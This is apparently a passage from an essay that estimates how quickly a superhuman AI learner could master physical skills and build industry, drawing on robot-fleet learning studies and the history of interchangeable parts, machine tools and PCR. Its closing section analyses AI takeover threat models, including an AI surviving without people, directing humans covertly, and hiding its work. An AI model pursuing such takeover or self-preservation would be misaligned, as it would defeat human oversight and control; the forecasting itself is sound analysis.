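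This caution does not prove that a simulation of an untested design would be wrong. A government that relies on a weapon to deter attack needs to be almost certain that it works, and may not get a second chance. A learner that only wanted a working machine tool could accept a design with a 70 per cent chance of success and try again if it failed. It would therefore need fewer trials than the weapons laboratories' standard of proof would require. But nobody has checked the laboratories' confidence with an explosion since 1992, so their record shows that experts are willing to rely on simulation, but not how often it would have been wrong.

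### Inside and outside the tested range

To estimate delay, we can reasonably assume that simulation can replace physical trials within the range where someone has checked it against reality. A new process lies at least partly outside that range. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Gayoung Lee, 2026) describes a small example in which engineers at Sandia National Laboratories used rockets to drive a full-size truck into a barrier, and will use the measurements to build a simulation of many other crashes. One physical trial may replace dozens if the other crashes are similar enough.

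A model can fit well within the range of the data and still fail outside it. Suppose an engineer has measured the wear on a bearing at speeds between 900 and 1,100 turns a minute. In one model, wear rises in proportion to speed, and in another it rises with the square of speed. If both give the correct wear at 1,000 turns, they differ by only about 10 per cent at either end of the range, and ordinary variation might hide that difference. At 5,000 turns, the second model gives five times as much wear as the first. More computing power can't show which model is right, but one test at 5,000 turns probably could.

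A new process usually combines familiar steps with a few unfamiliar ones. The learner could simulate the familiar steps and physically test only the unfamiliar ones and any new interactions between steps. This might remove most of the trials, but the remaining ones would be those whose results are hardest to predict.

The main objection to the rule is that past data may already cover the range. A reader of Understanding AI made this point using the example of skyscrapers, and asked why planning could reduce the number of tests to one but never to none. In principle, planning could eliminate testing if earlier measurements already answered every question that mattered. Engineers can build a new skyscraper without a full-size prototype because others have measured the strength of steel and concrete many times, and because they make the building stronger than their calculations require. For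 the tallest buildings they also test scale models in wind tunnels.

London's Millennium Bridge shows how hard it can be to know whether past data is enough. When the footbridge opened in June 2000, it swayed sideways so much that its operators closed it within days. People had adjusted their steps to the movement and made it worse, which the designers had not allowed for. Yozo Fujino and colleagues had described the same behaviour on a Japanese footbridge in 1993, so a learner that had read everything might have predicted the problem, which supports the objection. But the engineers still had to send groups of people across the bridge to measure how strongly they pushed it before they could design a fix.

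Past data may also leave out a tacit detail, such as the length of the TEA laser's lead. A simulation based only on the circuit diagram would have predicted a working laser. But a learner that included the lead in its model could have varied the length at random, much as OpenAI's team varied the weight of the cube, and found that the laser worked only when the lead was short. Simulation can sometimes reveal tacit knowledge before anyone has built anything, but only if the learner's model includes the right detail.

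## Copying a learned skill to many machines

Once a learner has a skill that works on one machine, it may need the same skill on a thousand others. People spread skills by apprenticeship, and every apprentice has to practise for as long as the last one did. Suppose a master can teach two apprentices at a time, training takes four years, and everyone who finishes starts teaching. One master becomes three after four years, nine after eight, and more than a thousand after 28. An AI developer with a thousand machines could copy the skill to all of them in an afternoon.

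### Weights and notes

A trained neural network's skill is stored in its weights. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-control model with about 5 billion weights, built by the company Physical Intelligence. At two bytes each, the weights fill 10 gigabytes, which a gigabit connection can download in under two minutes. On an identical robot in identical conditions, the copy would work as well as the original.

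Nobody can read a robot's weights and explain how it folds a shirt, so the skill remains tacit. But anyone who has the file of weights can copy the skill, which isn't possible with a craftsman's know-how.

An AI system can also keep notes on what it learns, as the *VPEvolve* agent did for each trial. Ai and colleagues created something similar by having a person coach a robot through jobs for which it had no robot training data, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, with spoken instructions like "open the air fryer". They then trained a second model on those instructions to direct the robot without human help, and the robot did roughly as well as it had with the human coach.

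Different AI models can share notes, and people can read them. But notes help only a machine that can already make the movements they call for. For example, the note "Open the air fryer" does not help a robot that cannot grip the handle.

### Hinton's argument

The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that copying also lets machines learn together. Thousands of copies of one network can each study different data. Each copy works out how its weights should change, and every copy then applies the average of those changes, so it benefits from the data all the others studied. This works because a given weight does the same job in every copy. People can't share knowledge this way because no two brains are wired the same, so one person's connection strengths would be useless to another. A pupil has to imitate the teacher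 instead, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton as saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share what they have learned. Linguists have estimated that speech conveys about 39 bits a second, so saying as much would take a person about 800 years. The comparison exaggerates the advantage, because many of those bits encode tiny or redundant adjustments, while a good teacher says only what matters. Copies also can't share experience that none of them has, such as running a particular chemical reactor, however fast their connection.

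### Robots that pool their experience

Robots usually share recordings of their attempts rather than changes to their model's weights. Each robot sends its recordings to a central computer, which trains a single model on all of them and sends the new version back to every robot.

Google used between 6 and 14 robot arms to train a shared network to pick household objects out of bins. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, report that the arms made about 800,000 attempts in two months. The arms began with random movements, which succeeded 10 to 30 per cent of the time, and detected automatically whether they had picked anything up. The researchers updated the network four times during those attempts. In a test with new objects, a network trained on roughly the first eighth of the attempts failed on 47.5 per cent of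 grasps, and one trained on all of them failed on 17.5 per cent. If ten arms were working on average, one arm would have needed about 20 months to make as many attempts.

*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) extended pooling from one laboratory to 21 institutions, which combined more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes the largest recent test, in which 96 two-armed robots of the same make and model practised packing a phone, charger, cable, case and manual into a box, a task that takes two to three minutes. The robots started with a policy that people had trained by demonstration and correction. After that, people only reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded. When a robot failed, software took the last few seconds before the failure and searched all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments. The shared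 policy then trained on those moments more often.

The robots made 9,834 attempts in one working day. On two robots that had contributed no data, the success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. People operating the robots by remote control succeeded 75 per cent of the time. The fleet logged 660 robot-hours, equal to one robot working non-stop for more than 27 days.

Small fleets did much worse. With 16 robots, the success rate reached only 86.7 per cent, and with eight the policy ended up worse than it had started. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so the small fleets also had less data, and eight robots might have caught up with more practice. But the researchers suggest that a small fleet's successes may not cover enough of the situations in which the policy fails.

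### Moving a skill to a different robot

A copied skill is much less reliable on another type of robot. Ai and colleagues tested their model's shirt folding on a pair of large industrial arms, although all their laundry data came from other robots, mostly a smaller and lighter type. The model succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice at operating robots but had also never folded a shirt with the large arms, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time on their first attempts. The model also changed its technique. On the small robots, operators usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth to the table, but on the large arms the model gripped the cloth from straight above.

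However, the model had already seen the large arms doing other jobs, so only the combination of robot and task was new. Its success rate was often above 90 per cent on tasks it had trained on, compared with 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks or new combinations. Ai and colleagues admit that their dataset is too big for them to be sure which tasks are new to the model.

Transfer works better if the model describes a movement in a format shared across robots, such as where the gripper should go, rather than as angles for one robot's joints. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that succeeded in 55 per cent of attempts at four tasks on a robot that had not been used to demonstrate them. Two versions without the full shared format succeeded in 7.5 and 12.5 per cent. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) describes a policy that uses only the positions of objects relative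 to the gripper. Its success rate averaged 80.2 per cent on five unfamiliar arms in simulation, compared with 33 per cent for the best earlier method.

New goals and longer tasks are still a problem. *SkelWAM* (2026) reports about 61 per cent success on ten unfamiliar robots when only the objects or their positions varied, but 15 per cent with new goals and 18 per cent on long tasks.

### What can go wrong with copies

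Machines that start out identical wear differently with use. Google's robot arms began with the same hardware, but after two months their gripper fingers had worn into different shapes. The network still worked because it used camera images to keep correcting the arm as it moved. A version that used only one image, taken before the arm moved, failed about twice as often. The variety may even have helped, since the network could not learn to rely on one perfect gripper. OpenAI's robot hand, by contrast, did much worse after changes to the equipment.

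A skill can also depend on a particular gripper or sensor. *Cloak* (2026) finds that the main obstacle to using a skill with a new gripper is how the gripper looks in the robot's own wrist camera. A model trained only on images of two metal jaws can fail when the camera shows five fingers. *Cloak* hid the gripper from the image, and the skill then transferred to a five-fingered hand, though the tests covered only simple movements that two fingertips can perform. In a simulated test in *PointPilot* (2026), an existing model's success rate at grabbing a roller fell from 100 to 21 per cent with a different type of arm. The success rate of PointPilot itself, which predicts how the object should move and leaves the rest to each arm's controller, fell from 98 to 79 per cent.

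The sites where the copies work also differ. Levine and colleagues expected their network to do badly on shelves, because it had practised only on flat surfaces. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) points out that a robot may practise for millions of steps and still meet something new when the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected. The weights sent to each machine can't reflect a site's peculiarities until some copy has worked there.

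Adjusting a model to a new site or task can damage skills it has already learned. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, taught real robot arms five tasks. Models that learned one task each scored 86.9 out of 100 on average. A single model that learned all five in turn averaged 31.4, and its score on the second task was zero. Mixing old examples into the new training raised the average to 97.2, and keeping even 2 per cent of the old examples prevented most of the loss.

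*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion. Zhu and colleagues reply that such studies used simulated tasks that were too alike, and that some of the tasks may have appeared in the models' earlier training. Either way, forgetting should not delay a careful learner much. It can store old examples and, unlike a human worker, save its old weights and reload them when it needs the old skill.

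Finally, all the copies make the same mistakes. In December 2023 a self-driving Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle. A few minutes later a second Waymo car with the same software hit the same pickup. The software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. A factory whose hundred workers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of spoiling a batch will lose about one batch in a hundred, but if it uses a hundred copies that share a flaw triggered by damp weather, it may lose every batch on the first wet day. However, a developer has to correct a shared flaw only once, and Waymo had updated its whole fleet by mid-January.

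### Learning during use

An apprentice improves a little every day, but most AI systems in late 2026 do not. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October, describes language models in use as "largely static". According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update them centrally every few weeks or months. Between updates, a model can use notes and the text of its current task, but its weights stay the same.

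Researchers are trying to change this. Google has proposed a "sleep" phase, in which a model trains on what it has recently read in order to retain it. The related paper, *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), acknowledges that models often overwrite old skills when they learn new ones in sequence. NEC Labs America's *Updating What AI Knows Without Breaking What It Already Knows* (2026) describes a method that stayed accurate through 1,000 edits to a model's knowledge, but correcting a fact is easier than acquiring a manual skill. The packing robots did learn on the job, receiving new versions of their policy as they worked, but they learned only one task, and people judged every attempt.

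This weakness may not last, and it matters less for slow physical work. If each round of trials takes 12 weeks, the trials limit the pace of the work even when the model updates only once a month.

### How long each new site takes

Copying a learned skill saves later machines most of the work of learning it, but the first machine still has to do all of that work. An AI that needs only one plant therefore gains almost nothing from being able to copy skills between sites.

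Each copy also needs a robot to do physical work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, but most belong to factories that are using them, and many have no cameras. With 500 suitable robots, a million copies can do only 500 jobs at a time. Hired people could do the work instead, but they can receive only written notes and would have to practise the movements themselves.

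A forecaster can estimate the time each site needs from five quantities: the days of setting up (S), the attempts needed to adjust the skill (A), the attempts needed to check it (V), the minutes each attempt takes including the reset (c), and the number of robots at the site that can practise (R). With an eight-hour day, which has 480 minutes, the time in working days is

S + (A + V) × c / (480 × R).

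The packing robots took about four minutes per attempt. Zhu and colleagues collected 300 to 500 demonstrations for each new task, so 300 is a cautious estimate for adjusting a task the model already knows. Sixty attempts without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the robot fails less than once in 20. Including two days to install the equipment, one robot would be ready in five working days.

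The total time depends heavily on how reliable the robot has to be. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts, which would raise the total to about 30 working days for one robot, or just under five for ten. Sites that are similar enough can share the checking, since all the copies have the same weights. If each attempt is a chemical batch that takes a whole day, even 20 attempts add 20 days.

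Adjustments can be made at many sites at once, so a hundred sites need not take a hundred times as long as one. The limit may be the number of crews available to install the machines. A hundred crews could have a hundred sites ready in five working days, while a single crew spending two days at each site would need 200 days for installation alone.

The formula leaves out conditions that have not occurred yet, such as summer humidity or a rare breakdown. It also assumes that every site needs the same number of attempts, A. A forecaster can test this by recording A at the first few sites. If the fifth site needs half as many attempts as the first, the shared model is learning how sites differ, and later sites should take less time. If A does not fall, later sites will need as much adjustment as the first.

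## Redesigning production so that it needs less skill

A learner can also change the product, the tools or the process so that nobody needs a particular craft, as adding a third wheel to a bicycle removes the need to balance. This may still require skill somewhere else, such as in making the tools. Engineers tried to take skill out of metalworking at the American armories, in Frederick Taylor's experiments and in the automation of machine tools after 1945. Biologists did something similar, much faster, with a method for copying DNA.

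### Muskets with interchangeable parts

A gunsmith of 1800 filed each part of a musket's lock, the firing mechanism, until it worked smoothly with the rest of that lock. The part would not work in any other lock (Raber, Malone and colleagues, 1989, *Conservative Innovators and Military Small Arms*). Even a repair therefore meant fitting a new part individually.

The alternative was to make every part to a standard size. In France in 1785, Honoré Blanc took 25 locks apart, mixed up the pieces and built 25 working locks from them, according to Works in Progress. His workers still shaped the parts with files and lathes, but they used jigs to guide the tools and gauges to check each part's size. Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in France, saw the demonstration and reported on Blanc's work.

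The US Army's Ordnance Department began to pursue uniform muskets in 1815, but those its Springfield armory made in 1819 and 1820 were still far from uniform. Inspectors took five of their locks apart and tried each part in the other four. The sear, a small catch, worked in 14 of the 20 swaps, the hammer in three, and the pan that held the priming powder in none.

John Hall, a gunmaker from New England, relied more on machines. In 1819 he signed a contract to make 1,000 rifles of his own design at the Harpers Ferry armory in Virginia. According to the National Park Service's *John H. Hall*, he spent several years equipping workshops and perfecting machinery. He built metal-cutting machines on heavy iron frames, and Financial History (2023) reports that unskilled men could make a complete rifle by operating them in sequence. In 1827 the Ordnance Department accepted that the parts of his rifles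 were interchangeable. By 1834 Simeon North, a contractor in Connecticut, was making the same rifle with parts that fitted Hall's.

Hall's rifles seem to have needed more handwork than an Ordnance officer claimed in 1832, when he wrote that Hall's machines left "very little dependent on manual labor". Raber and colleagues examined a museum's collection of the rifles and found that, on every one, someone had finished the closely fitting surfaces of the breech with a file. In the 1827 tests, experienced men with files took only about a third longer than the machines, so other armories may have had little reason to buy such machines.

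The Springfield Armory achieved practical interchangeability of parts in 1849, 34 years after the Ordnance Department set that goal. Filing took 30 per cent of the labour of making a musket there in 1820 and 29 per cent in 1850, and its share did not fall to 12 per cent until 1878. In 1864, the best-paid mechanics still did more than half the work on the tumbler, a part of the lock, by filing it to fit a gauge. Raber and colleagues conclude that Springfield and other armories succeeded in the 1840s mainly because they had many more skilled filers than before.

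The gauges and jigs had changed which skills the work required. An early gunsmith had to plan the whole job and cope with poor files and uneven iron. His successors had better materials and more guidance, but they needed a finer sense of touch to judge how well a part sat in its gauge. They could also check a part without the rest of the lock and without asking a master, which probably made the skill easier to learn.

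Some of the 34 years had little to do with engineering. Smith's *Harpers Ferry Armory and New Technology* (1980) describes how local politics and social conditions affected managers' decisions at the armory. Craftsmen in the musket shop also clashed with the men making Hall's interchangeable parts, according to *How the Nineteenth Century Soldier Got* (1994), which draws on Smith's research.

The government also had to keep paying, because until the Civil War interchangeable weapons cost no less than those from ordinary contractors. Trebat (2023) argues that mass production grew out of this public effort, disputing the economic historian David Landes, who credited the market. The costs support Trebat's view of the early decades, since a buyer who only wanted cheap muskets would have had little reason to keep paying for interchangeable ones. Private industry took longer. According to Works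 in Progress, which draws on the historian David Hounshell, more than a century passed between the first armory methods and Henry Ford's truly interchangeable parts.

### Taylor's slide rule

A machinist using a lathe has to decide how fast to run it and how far the tool should advance with each turn. Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, began experiments in 1880 to replace the machinist's judgement with rules. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he explains that the right answer depended on twelve variables, such as the hardness of the metal and the shape of the tool. He studied one variable at a time, and the work took 26 years, largely because holding the other eleven constant was much harder than measuring the effect of the twelfth.

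Taylor estimated that his teams recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments. His standard test ran a tool for 20 minutes. At that rate, ten lathes running day and night would finish 40,000 tests in about eight weeks. Most of the 26 years therefore went to preparing the tests, interpreting them and waiting between periods of research. A learner could also need fewer tests if it varied several things at once, as the algorithms in the etching contest did, but it would still need large amounts of uniform metal to cut.

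The results were too complicated to use in a workshop. Taylor's colleagues first tried overlaying sets of curves, and Henry Gantt spent about a year and a half on a faster method. According to Taylor's *Shop Management*, Carl Barth then solved the problem in 1900 with a slide rule at the Bethlehem Steel Company. A mechanic could set the variables on it and read off the answer in less than half a minute, without understanding the mathematics. Today a computer could do this part of the work almost instantly.

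Taylor tells of a machinist who had made the same parts for ten to twelve years and lost easily to a man with a slide rule who had never seen the job. Taylor chose the example and was promoting his own system. The machinist's equipment also put him at a disadvantage. *The Principles of Scientific Management* says that machine makers set speeds by guesswork and that fewer than one machine in a hundred had speeds close to correct, so he would have needed new pulleys as well as better rules.

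The slide rule did not give managers control of the work. Taylor had wanted to stop machinists from deliberately working slowly, which he called "soldiering". In *Social choice in machine design* (1979), the historian David Noble cites the sociologist Donald Roy, who took a job in a machine shop in the 1940s and found the practice still thriving. Thirty years later, Michael Burawoy studied the same shop and concluded that the way the men worked with their machines kept managers from forcing more work out of them. A learner would avoid this problem if it ran its own robots, but might face it if it hired machinists.

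### Recording the machinist or replacing him

In 1946 and 1947, General Electric and a few smaller firms developed record-playback, a way to automate machine tools. A machinist made one part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them to make more. The machinist never had to explain what he was doing. Companies that film workers to train robots hope to capture skill in much the same way.

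Numerical control removed the need for a machinist to demonstrate the work. A programmer calculated the tool's path from a drawing of the part and coded it on tape as hundreds or thousands of instructions. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at MIT demonstrated a working numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

Few of the MIT engineers had machining experience, and according to Noble they expected to reproduce a machinist's skill easily. Programming turned out to be the main obstacle. Graduate students wrote the first programs by hand, which was slow and tedious. In 1956 Douglas Ross proposed a general programming system called APT, but it remained unreliable for a long time. The military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. The Air Force also budgeted for more than 100 of the machines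 when only one complete machine existed, and paid to install and maintain them in its contractors' factories. Even so, less than 2 per cent of American machine tools used numerical control in the late 1970s.

Noble argues that managers preferred numerical control partly because it gave them power over labour. With record-playback, the machinist still chose the speeds and the number of cuts, and so how much he produced. One man who saw it demonstrated said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." General Electric had just been through the biggest strike in its history, led by machinists. Rough Type's *The politics of programming* describes another system, Specialmatic, which a machinist could program at the machine. A trade magazine praised it, but it never sold well.

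Noble developed the argument in *Forces of Production* (1984), which had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to *David Noble*, from the Society for the History of Technology. Much of the case against the argument comes from his own evidence. The Air Force wanted complex shapes, cut along four or five axes, that neither hand control nor record-playback could produce. Numerical control was also expected to save more on jigs and templates, and the Air Force was paying for it. Someone also has to make a new recording whenever the design changes.

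A critic can also say that managers wanted control only because it would raise profits. Noble replies that this explanation hides the conflict between managers and workers, and that firms rarely checked afterwards whether the machines had paid for themselves. His interviews are good evidence that managers valued control, but they don't show that firms would otherwise have chosen record-playback. His argument is strongest for small workshops making simple parts, because they could have used record-playback without programmers or computers.

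Noble also thought that the cost and complexity of numerical control favoured large firms. That advantage seems to have faded. According to a letter to The New York Review of Books, plants with more than 100 employees had 60 per cent of all machine tools in 1983 and the same share of numerically controlled ones.

The programs did not contain everything the machinist knew. Tools wore down, drills wandered, and metal castings sprang back after cutting, so an operator had to keep adjusting the machine. Many manufacturers first assigned unskilled people to the new machines, then realized their mistake. Operators often turned the speed down to 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed rate. When managers locked the controls to prevent this, operators also could not make the adjustments needed to produce good parts.

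Noble compared two plants that used the same type of machine. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, operators could not edit the programs, so a fault during the evening could stop a machine until the programmers returned. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators changed the programs as they worked. When satisfied, they saved a corrected tape, which a programmer approved for later use. This turned some of the operators' know-how into a record that others could copy.

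### From golden hands to a bought machine

The polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, copies a chosen piece of DNA. Heat separates the two strands, cooling lets short pieces of DNA attach at each end of the target, and an enzyme then builds a matching strand along each one. Each cycle roughly doubles the number of copies, so 20 cycles turn one copy into about a million. Kary Mullis first tried the method in 1983 at the Cetus Corporation in California.

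When PCR still depended on the "golden hands" that Dennis describes, heat destroyed the enzyme in every cycle, so someone had to keep adding more. In 1985 engineers built a prototype machine that added the enzyme automatically. Sharrer's *Mr. Cycle* describes this machine as helping to turn PCR into a practical technique. Cetus scientists then switched to a heat-resistant enzyme from a hot-spring bacterium, and the machine only had to change the temperature. The new enzyme thus made both the technician's repeated work and much of the original machine unnecessary.

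PCR machines were on sale by 1987. *Biotechnology Unzipped* describes a later one that was about the size of a microwave oven and cost $7,000. The user put in the samples, closed the lid, entered some numbers and waited. A research project by Michael Lynch and Kathleen Jordan, described by Grantome, followed PCR as companies packaged it for hospitals and forensic laboratories.

Users still need some skill. Dennis says they have to learn to use their own laboratory's machine, although they no longer need to have studied with the inventor. They also have to keep stray DNA out of the samples, because the reaction may copy it a millionfold too.

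### What took the time

The table gives the time from each project's start to its first working version, which matters most to a learner that needs only one plant.

| Redesign | Start | First working version | Years | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's interchangeable rifle | 1819 | 1827 | 8 | Springfield's muskets became interchangeable in 1849 |
| Taylor's slide rule | 1880 | 1900 | 20 | Experiments continued until 1906 |
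| Numerical control | 1949 | 1952 | 3 | Under 2 per cent of US machine tools in the late 1970s |
| PCR machine | 1983 | 1985 | 2 | On sale by 1987 |

Hall spent much of his eight years building machines that he could not have bought. Springfield also had to wait for better cutters for its milling machines, because the early cutters had fine teeth that clogged on a heavy cut. A learner today could buy accurate machine tools and measuring equipment, so it would not have to repeat most of this work. But it could face a similar delay if its new process needed a machine that did not yet exist.

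Taylor's delay came from experiments and calculation, and a superhuman learner could probably greatly shorten both. It could also write programs for numerical control much faster than the MIT students did. PCR took so little time partly because the equipment was small and a trial lasted only hours, which would help any learner.

Persuasion and investment explain much of what happened after the first versions worked. A learner that owned its plant would not have to persuade machinists or hundreds of other firms. It would still need money, and the Air Force's spending shows how much a new method can cost before it pays for itself. A learner that could design machines easily but could not borrow money might spend longer waiting for a machine than designing it.

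### Skill that moves to the toolmaker

Optimists can reply that each redesign only moved the tacit knowledge elsewhere. When the armories introduced milling machines, they needed people to build them, sharpen the cutters and make fixtures to hold each part in place. By the late nineteenth century, toolmaking had become a trade of its own. In the 1970s, Noble visited four plants with highly automated machining systems and found that the systems broke down often and depended on skilled maintenance workers and computer operators.

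The Springfield armory's two wartime expansions support the optimists. The armory hired many more workers shortly before the War of 1812, and the quality of its muskets fell. In 1861 it expanded enormously with little loss of quality, because metalworkers in other industries had by then learned similar skills. The armory still needed these skilled workers, even with its gauges and machines.

But the new skill can be easier to obtain than the old one. A toolmaker's good fixture improves every part that passes through it, while a filer improves one part at a time. In the First World War, American factories at first made an Enfield rifle whose parts skilled men had to match by hand. After the factories switched to a version with standardized parts, one man could assemble more than five times as many rifles, according to Raber and colleagues. A learner could hire a few toolmakers or buy finished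 machines instead of training hundreds of fitters, unless the only supplier refused to sell. Maintenance might remain a problem for longer, because a new machine may run for months before it first breaks down.

Suppose a pump needs a seal that a skilled fitter cuts by hand, and a learner would need 200 trials, one a day, to master the cut. The learner could instead redesign the pump to take a moulded seal. If the design takes two weeks, the mould takes six and each of three corrections takes two, the new seal is ready in 14 weeks, or 98 days. But if every correction also needs a new mould, which adds six weeks each time, the redesign takes 32 weeks, or 224 days, which is 24 days longer than learning the cut. The learner may not know beforehand which will happen, but with enough equipment it could start both projects at once and use whichever seal worked first.

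## Adding up the delay: weeks, years or decades

A learner can often reach the same capability by several routes, such as cutting a pump seal by hand, moulding it or buying it. For any one route, the delay is roughly

building time + rounds × cycle time + adjustment on site.

Building time is the time needed to build whatever the first trial requires, such as a workshop, a test rig or a factory. Rounds × cycle time is the time spent learning. Hired experts, recordings, simulation and accelerated tests can all reduce it. Adjustment is the time it takes to get the method working reliably where the learner means to use it.

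This formula is a way to add up the delays, and no study has tested it. It leaves out lawsuits, shortages of money and attempts to stop the learner. It measures the delay from when a superhuman learner begins work, so it excludes the years before anyone builds one.

### The quickest route and the longest chain

When several routes lead to one capability, the delay is the time the quickest one takes. If a learner could master cutting the seal by hand in 200 days, mould one in 98 or have one delivered in 20, the delay is 20 days, however difficult the craft is.

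When a plan needs several capabilities, the learner has to wait for the slowest. If work on one cannot start until another is ready, their times add up. The total delay is therefore the time taken by the longest chain of dependent steps, which project planners call the critical path. Suppose a pump needs the seal, a control program that takes a day to write, and an alloy that the learner would need two years to make. The pump would take two years. Writing the program twice as fast would not shorten the delay, but a supplier who could deliver the alloy in 12 weeks would cut it to 12 weeks.

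Pessimists tend to argue from the quickest route to a capability, as Lee's critic did about nanotechnology. One quick route is enough for a single capability, but a plan may need dozens of capabilities and a quick route to each.

Optimists tend to base their argument on the longest supply chains. Lee does so in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, where he lists jobs such as mining, logging and moving through crawl spaces to connect fibre-optic cables. If an essential material comes from a mine in Chile, he says, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots can't. Many economists reason similarly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, describes a paper by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which "weak links" in production hold back growth. In their figures, AI raises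 output by 4 per cent by 2040, and an explosion in growth perhaps becomes detectable some time after 2100.

A weak link delays the plan only if there is no way around it. Lee himself thinks, for example, that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, though people might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

A plan is more likely to finish on time if there is more than one route to each capability it needs. If a plan needs 20 capabilities, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready within a year, the chance that all 20 will be ready is only 12 per cent, as with the robot's 20-step job. If each capability has a second, equally good and independent route, the chance rises to 82 per cent. Real routes often share a weakness, though. Two designs for a chip-printing machine may both need mirrors that only Zeiss can make.

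### Three worked examples

The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Example | Building | Rounds × cycle time | Adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital skill | None | 100 × 10 minutes | None | 17 hours |
| Bench process | 2 weeks | 10 × 3 days | 1 week | About 7 weeks |
| Heavy industry | 104 weeks | 12 × 12 weeks | 26 weeks | 274 weeks, or 5.3 years |

The digital skill might be finding faults in a kind of software, where a computer can check each batch of attempts in ten minutes. The bench process might be making a new glue that takes three days to set and test. The heavy industry might be a chip plant, which takes almost 2,800 times as long as the digital skill, although it needs only about an eighth as many rounds.

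A better learner might need three rounds in the chip plant instead of 12. That would save more than two years, but the plant would still take 3.2 years. Even a learner that got everything right with no rounds at all would need 2.5 years for building and adjustment.

Faster building would also shorten the delay. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, while similar projects outside China typically take two years or more (Denain and Rivière, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Epoch AI, 2026). With eight months of building and three rounds, the heavy industry in the example would take a little under two years. A chip plant is harder to build than a car factory, so this may be too fast for some industries.

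Suppose the learner needs four such industries, and work on each can't begin until the previous one can supply it. The first might make a pure material, the second a component from that material, the third a machine from those components, and the fourth a product with those machines. The total delay is then 21 years, or almost 13 if each industry takes only three rounds.

Few plans would require such a strict sequence. Builders could put up all four plants at once, so that only the trials and adjustment had to follow one another. That would take 15 years with 12 rounds of trials and adjustment per industry, or just under seven years with three rounds. If none of the industries depended on the others, all four would be ready in 5.3 years. A forecast of decades therefore needs an argument that the industries must come one after another, as well as evidence that each is slow.

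The heavy-industry figure can be compared with at least one real case. Denain and Rivière report that the United States, with massive government funding, took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War. Its engineers were not superhuman learners, but they could draw on a large chemical industry. One case can't confirm the illustrative figures, but it suggests they are roughly right for a single industry.

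The formula can also help check a thought experiment by Lee, who imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine working properly. Building time is close to zero here, so the decades would have to come almost entirely from learning. At 12 weeks a round, 20 years is about 87 consecutive rounds. Learning could take that many if engineers could find each fault only after fixing the one before, but they can test many single steps without finishing a wafer, and can test different machines at the same time. A superhuman learner would probably need far fewer rounds, unless machines broke faster than it learned to repair them.

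Cotra gives two other reasons to doubt that the delay would be so long. Companies would profit from automating the Taiwanese workers' jobs, so they may already have trained AI on much of what those workers know. A more capable AI might also read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts the value of training AI on what the workers know. He suspects that the routine work in chip plants is mostly automated already, and that the people who remain are there because machines sometimes need fixing. Those repairs would be the hardest part to record, because each kind of fault may be rare.

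### What decides the answer

Five questions account for most of the difference between weeks and decades.

1. Does the aim need new industry, or can the learner use what people already run? This matters most, because ordering a part from a working factory replaces all the terms in the formula with a delivery time. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, people probably lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027, before the AI has built its robot factories. It gets that far by giving governments and companies good advice. An AI that wanted to survive without any people would need far more industry of its own.

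2. How long is the slowest essential cycle? Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* that advanced AI could make chips in a third of the 90 days that advanced ones take now. If the 12-week cycle in the example fell to four weeks, the heavy industry would take 3.4 years, almost as large a saving as cutting the rounds to three. Binder also lists processes with physical limits, such as concrete setting, catalysts settling into use and living things growing.

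3. How many rounds have to follow one another? This depends on how much the learner gets from each result, on how many trials it can run at once, and on whether one problem hides another.

4. Will people cooperate, knowingly or not? Cotra asks about people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society in this way at least a decade before robots could replace everyone. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, whereas Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough if millions of robots did most of the work.

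5. How many robot bodies does the plan need, and how many are available? A learner that has 10,000 suitable robots and needs ten million must double its stock ten times. That takes a decade at one doubling a year and five years at two. If 10,000 are enough, the number of robots causes no delay at all.

The answers also affect one another. Cooperative workers can stand in for missing robots, and existing suppliers can remove the slowest cycle from the plan. An AI that had to keep its work secret might lose both advantages and start with much more to build.

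### Forecasts of AI-run industry

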